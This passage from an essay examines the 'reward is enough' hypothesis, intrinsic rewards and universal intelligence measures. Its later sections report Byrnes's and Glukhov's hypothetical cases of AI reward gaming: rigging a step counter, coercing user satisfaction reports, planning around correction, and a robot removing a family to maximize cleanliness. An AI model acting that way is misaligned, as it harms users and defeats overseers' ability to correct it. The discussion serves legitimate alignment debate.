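However, the agent has to adopt the goals. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, show what happens if it doesn't. They extend Legg and Hutter's measure to include negative rewards, or punishments. Every environment then has a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign. They choose a programming language in which the shortest programs for both versions are the same length, so the measure gives both equal weight.

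An agent that ignores the tester's rewards behaves identically in an environment and its mirror image, so its two scores cancel. The bird with the bonus scores 0.041 when each worm earns 0.0001 and −0.041 in the mirror image, where each worm earns −0.0001. Its scores also cancel in every other pair of environments, so its total is exactly 0 however good it is at finding worms.

An agent that seeks out punishment gets a negative score. Alexander and Hutter compare it to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-false test. This is as hard as answering every question right, so we might assume the person did it on purpose. Alexander and Hutter therefore also consider ignoring the minus sign, and regard both versions as equally valid. The signed score measures performance, and the unsigned score measures how consistently an agent can push its reward to either extreme. But ignoring the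 minus sign adds credit only for pursuing the exact opposite of the tester's goals, so a bird that cares about worms and ignores the tester's rewards still gets 0.

A tester can often solve this problem by offering the agent something it already wants. As Legg and Hutter note, a dog may always be working for treats, but its trainer can make the treats depend on almost any trick. Similarly, people take tests for money, good marks or pride. The tester still needs to know something about the agent's own reward, since a dog might get a low score just because it doesn't like the treat.

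The weights also depend on the programming language the tester chooses, since a program can be short in one language and long in another. Alexander and Hutter point out that we could even measure chess intelligence by choosing a language in which chess environments are the easiest to program. They suggest that this flexibility might be an advantage, because there may be many kinds of intelligence.

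### Knowledge as a common goal

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, has the highest possible universal intelligence. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau objects that AIXI isn't fully autonomous and proposes an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), such agents can be implemented like a reward maximizer that learns by updating probabilities, with only the quantity they maximize changed.

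Knowledge is appealing as a reward partly because it is less arbitrary than most others. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes knowledge as an objective quantity once someone has chosen the possible worlds and their starting probabilities.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau and colleagues define an agent that doesn't have the noisy-television problem, because it seeks information and doesn't count noise as information. They prove that it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it couldn't escape.

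We could score agents with very different goals by their knowledge. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) did something similar in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, using recordings of agents playing Atari games and Minecraft. They calculated how varied each agent's observations were, how much information it gained and how much control it had over its future. All three measures correlated more strongly with similarity to human players than with the games' rewards.

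Knowledge alone is a poor measure of competence. A test that measured only knowledge would give a high score to a forager that learned everything about berries and then starved. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is intelligent because it contains a lot of knowledge, and they require an agent to be able to use what it knows.

### Human standards for machines

In practice, people choose the problems for an AI benchmark and decide what counts as success, without asking how much internal reward a system collected while solving them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also uses human standards, and defines AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligent, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so on virtually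 all tasks of human interest.

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the report, which uses universal intelligence as a rough guide to what a more general system would be. For readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad, the report also mentions limiting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". This would make the measure more relevant to people, but a system with other objectives could score badly on it and still be very good at achieving them.

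## Whether internal rewards support or undermine the definition

Silver and colleagues present "reward is enough" as a hypothesis, but Sutton comes close to treating it as a definition. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), he tells the psychologist Stephen Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The hypothesis is supposed to explain why a squirrel has a memory, and research on internal rewards could undermine that explanation. The same research could leave the definition unaffected, because it only sets a standard for calling the squirrel intelligent.

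### Maximization at two levels

The case that internal rewards support the hypothesis goes like this:

1. An animal learns by trying to maximize its internal reward.
2. Evolution gave the animal that reward because ancestors that had it left more descendants.
3. Leaving descendants is a kind of reward too.
4. Therefore, the animal's abilities serve reward maximization both within its life and over evolutionary time.

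On this argument, curiosity is no exception. In the boxes experiment, the search selected a reward for opening boxes because agents with that reward ate more. Silver and colleagues already accept most of this. They allow the internal reward to differ from the goal it serves, and they call reproductive success "one possible reward signal" behind natural intelligence.

The third premise is the weak one. In their 2021 article, a reward is an observation that the agent receives at every time step, and no animal receives its fitness that way. We could treat the whole population as the agent and mutations as its actions, but then "agent" in the third premise would no longer mean something that makes decisions, as it does in the first.

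Critics argue that the hypothesis faces a dilemma over what "reward" means. If it means fitness, the hypothesis is hard to deny but adds little to the claim that intelligence evolved because it helped animals reproduce. Gershman finds that claim reasonable but not much help in working out the principles behind intelligent behaviour. If "reward" means the signal an animal learns from during its life, the hypothesis is more interesting, but some abilities don't come from such learning. Silver and colleagues themselves give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything.

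Sutton's answer, as he told Hanson, is that reward is enough for the problem, "not for the solution". Reward defines the agent's problem, and the agent may solve it with reflexes, a model of the world or anything else that works. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton similarly says that an agent learns its model of the world by seeing what follows from its actions, and that reward is only a small part of what the model predicts. The agent still needs the model to collect much reward.

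The gazelle's inborn reflex can count as part of the solution, because it keeps the animal alive to collect later rewards. But then an internal reward, such as an inborn taste for novelty, could also be part of the solution, since evolution supplied both for the same reason. In that case, the reward that defines the problem is fitness, and the hypothesis again reduces to the claim that intelligence evolved because it was useful. If the taste for novelty is part of the problem instead, the hypothesis assumes it and so can't explain it.

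### When the right objective isn't enough

The birds that hunted for worms suggest an argument against the hypothesis:

1. A bird whose reward was exactly its designer's objective got stuck after about one worm.
2. An otherwise identical bird with an extra reward for neglected actions ate hundreds.
3. Therefore, part of the explanation for the better bird's success lies in whatever chose its reward.

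The conclusion follows, but a defender can reply that the unsuccessful bird didn't maximize its reward. Silver and colleagues claim that maximizing reward in a complex world takes intelligence, so a bird that fails to do so isn't a counterexample. If the conjecture about unbounded agents is right, a perfect maximizer wouldn't need the extra reward.

However, Silver and colleagues' conjecture about learning by trial and error is about limited agents, not perfect maximizers. They restrict the agent to what its machinery can do, and they point out that the world keeps changing while it thinks, so an animal that is still deciding whether to run from a lion may get eaten. The bird is a small reason for caution about the conjecture, because it had the right objective and still made no progress. Changing its reward helped, but giving it a memory of where it had looked helped more, so the experiment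 doesn't prove that limited agents need a separate reward. It does mean that a theory of how they become intelligent has to explain where their rewards come from, or else assume that they learn well enough without help.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that even a very capable agent needs some guidance from outside. In the 2021 article, Silver and colleagues write that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness must learn to recognize utensils, predict mess from conversation and encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov replies that the robot could also maximize cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family, so a person has to give it rules and check them again whenever the household gains a pet or a child.

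A robot that got rid of the family might still be highly intelligent, so this example doesn't refute the idea that pursuing reward produces intelligence. But it weakens the claim that the robot must develop the abilities on the list, because a robot in an empty house wouldn't need to learn to encourage children. The abilities a robot needs to earn a reward depend partly on which shortcuts the designer has ruled out.

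Glukhov also thinks the hypothesis revives behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an animal's history of rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues say their view differs because their agents can build and use internal states. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists allowed for internal states but thought them secondary. Sutton gave Hanson a more convincing reply, which is that reinforcement learning researchers mostly study what goes on inside the agent, such as how it forms a value function or a model, and behaviourists did not.

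If a designer's objective explains the agent's reward, the designer's objective needs an explanation too. Reward can still explain behavior despite this regress. For example, hunger explains why squirrels remember where their nuts are, even though hunger itself has an explanation. But reward maximization can't be the whole explanation of intelligence, because for animals the chain of explanations ends in natural selection, which has no objective.

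Another objection, from Gershman, is that making up new objectives is part of intelligence. Sutton thinks someone who wants a car, a house and good relationships has a single goal, reward, and is choosing among strategies for getting it. This view is hard to test because he also says that "we don't know what our rewards are". He calls the idea of a single number his "null hypothesis", which he will keep as long as he can.

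### Whether the origin of a goal matters

A defender of the definition could decline to explain rewards at all:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. An agent can be good or bad at achieving a goal whoever or whatever supplied it.
3. Therefore, the origin of an agent's goals has no bearing on how intelligent it is.

This fits McCarthy's definition and much of what Sutton says. Sutton told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence" but that "the reward function is arbitrary". For a chess player it could be about winning, and for a squirrel it could be about getting nuts. Going into medicine to please her parents doesn't make a doctor less skilled.

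The argument is sound within its limits, but it leaves out the explanation that made the hypothesis interesting. It also requires a way to tell what an agent's goal is. The notes *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence* summarize a short 2016 piece in which Sutton borrows Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour.

If we applied this to the two birds without knowing their reward functions, we would probably conclude that only the bird that toured the rows wanted worms. But the stuck bird's reward comes entirely from worms, while the touring bird's comes mostly from its bonus. So if we identify goals by what makes behaviour understandable, an agent's goal can differ from its reward. The argument is therefore a better defence of McCarthy's definition, which mentions only goals, than of a definition that mentions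 reward.

Sutton doesn't seem to treat all rewards as equally good, either. Just after telling Patel that the reward function is arbitrary, he says it should also include a component for the agent's growing understanding of its environment, which he calls an intrinsic motivation. "Should" implies a standard for comparing rewards. If that standard is how capable the agent becomes, Sutton is recommending a reward because it serves a further objective, which is also how Singh and colleagues choose rewards in their searches.

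### Pebbles and narrow peaks

The two lines of work disagree most about how much the choice of reward matters. Silver and colleagues suggest intelligence may be "quite robust" to it. Even an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might learn to quarry stone and shape new pebbles. But in the hungry-thirsty experiment, only a narrow range of penalties for thirst helped, and Booth and colleagues could change the ranking of rewards by adjusting one of the learner's settings.

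Part of the conflict disappears because the two sides measure different things. Agents without a penalty for thirst could also learn to find food and water, but they ate less. Silver and colleagues claim that many different rewards will produce abilities like navigation, which doesn't imply that agents will eat the same amount under all of them.

But sometimes the reward determines whether an agent learns much. The Capture the Flag agents learned nothing from the game's result alone. OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2 learned about ten times more slowly when its reward depended only on winning or losing than when its designers based the reward on many events in the game.

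The pebble collector would face the same problem as its plans became more ambitious. On a beach, it would soon pick up a round pebble by accident and could learn to look for more. But suppose a pebble company delivers its first pebble only after 50 correct decisions in a row, each between two options. An agent that chose at random would succeed about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, or roughly a quadrillion.

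Patel asked Sutton about a similar case, in which a start-up founder gets paid once in ten years. Sutton answered that the value function provides feedback in the meantime. When the founder makes progress, her prediction of success goes up, and the increase reinforces whatever she just did. This works if she can already recognize progress. Someone who has never sold a company has to get that ability from something other than the reward, perhaps a good model of the world or people who have done it before.

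Silver and colleagues allow agents to use all of these sources, so a capable agent might learn from a reward that a simpler agent could not learn from. AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, is a possible example. Silver and Sutton (2025) report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. The human proofs presumably made it much easier to find the first successes to learn from.

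A rich environment makes more abilities useful for any given reward. No reward could lead the forager to develop language on its three-by-three grid, because there is no other agent to talk to. Slides for a 2025 McGill University course lecture on the article by Silver and colleagues describe most environments in reinforcement learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough". The grid experiments therefore can't refute the claim about pebbles.

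But a richer world also makes any agent more limited by comparison. In Sequoia's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the world is massively more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents, and that an agent's approximations "will be severe". A separate reward helped Sorg and colleagues' birds most when they could plan a little but not far enough. If real agents are always in that position, we should expect some rewards to work far better than others, no matter how many eventually lead to intelligence.

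The claim also seems to depend on the reward being hard to exhaust. The pebble collector gets 1 for every pebble without limit, so it always has a reason to find a better method. If it instead got 1 at every step for holding a pebble, it would only need to pick one up and keep hold of it, although a far-sighted agent might also learn to guard it. A squirrel's reward is more like the one for holding a pebble, because a full squirrel gains nothing from another nut today. It needs to be intelligent largely because winter is coming, so the reward alone doesn't explain its intelligence.

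Silver and colleagues did not test the claim with experiments in their 2021 article. A direct test would give the same learners many different rewards in increasingly rich worlds and measure their abilities separately from the reward they collected.

The McGill slides propose a different slogan, "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". This gives more of the credit to the environment and doesn't require every goal to be a single number, but it doesn't explain where the goals come from. The slides also claim that, under certain circumstances, it is "surprisingly easy" for people to come up with the right reward functions. They cite Abel and colleagues, who gave an efficient procedure for finding a Markov reward whenever a suitable one exists. But the procedure needs a complete model of the environment and an exact statement of which behaviour is acceptable. Booth and colleagues' experts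 had to work out a reward from a description of the task, and about half got it wrong.

### Rewards that adapt

By 2025 Silver and Sutton, who had co-written the article, were proposing rewards that change as the agent learns. They argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. In much current training, a person judges an answer before anyone has tried it, so the system can't discover a good idea that the person fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which depend on consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels could also serve as rewards.

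They repeat the argument that a single signal of this kind might be enough to produce broad intelligence. But they concede that pursuing one signal doesn't seem to give people an assistant they can direct towards their own goals. They suggest having a neural network calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and adjusting the network according to how satisfied the user is.

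Suppose the network gives a fitness assistant a reward of 1 for every thousand steps its user walks and 1 for every hour the user sleeps. A day with 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 25, while a day with 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep scores 16, so the assistant pushes for the longer walk. The user is soon exhausted and reports being unhappy, so the network cuts the reward for a thousand steps to 0.2. The two days now score 9 and 9.6, and the assistant starts recommending more sleep.

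Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization at two levels. In a footnote, they say that human feedback can be seen as the one overall reward, which the system maximizes by constructing an intrinsic reward function. They cite the 2004 playroom paper by Singh, Barto and Chentanez for intrinsic reward. This arrangement is very close to the optimal reward problem, with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness, so it supports the view that agents can maximize reward at both levels. It also implies that it is worth learning which internal reward to use. That is consistent with the pebble example if many rewards would make an agent capable but only a few would make it useful to a particular person.

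Silver and Sutton think adaptable rewards could make AI safer. If people became alarmed at a system making too many paperclips, the system's reward could change before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thinks the plan would fail. He argues that choosing flexibly among rewards doesn't help if every one of them leads a powerful agent to do something terrible. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could take the user's step counter and attach it to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's satisfaction could force the user to report being satisfied. Byrnes gives the same reply to the footnote about human feedback. He expects correction by trial and error to work only until agents can foresee the correction and plan around it.

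Byrnes invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward and offers to explain how an agent could exploit it, though he thinks a safe one probably exists. He agrees that agents of this kind could become far more capable than people, and his worry depends on it, so his objection doesn't count against the reward-is-enough hypothesis. It does limit the two-level view, because searching for a good internal reward works only as long as the agent can't control the score at the upper level. Sorg and colleagues' birds had no way to change the count of worms, but an assistant that talks to its user all day could influence the user's feedback.

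One of his examples is harder to reconcile with the definition. Some people who are addicted to opioids take naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids, and so deliberately weaken one of their own rewards. This seems intelligent, but it is odd behaviour for a reward maximizer. A defender could say that these people expect more reward from a life without addiction. That may well be true, but the defender could also say that people who refuse naltrexone expect more reward from refusing it. Without an independent way to measure someone's total reward, the claim that people maximize it is compatible with either choice.

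Silver is now trying to put his side of the argument into practice. He left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, say the company aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through experience, without imitating people, "in a world built to teach it". If this succeeds, it will be much better evidence for the 2021 conjecture than AlphaZero was. But the people who build that world will choose what the agent encounters and in what order, and they can use those choices to make up for the agent's weaknesses, much as a designer can with a well-chosen reward.

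Sutton, who founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, is sceptical of worlds that people build. He told Sequoia that any simulation of the real world is "microscopic", and he and Javed want agents to learn from their own experience and make their own simulations. The real world is not arranged to teach such an agent, so its progress will depend more on how it learns and on the reward it starts with.
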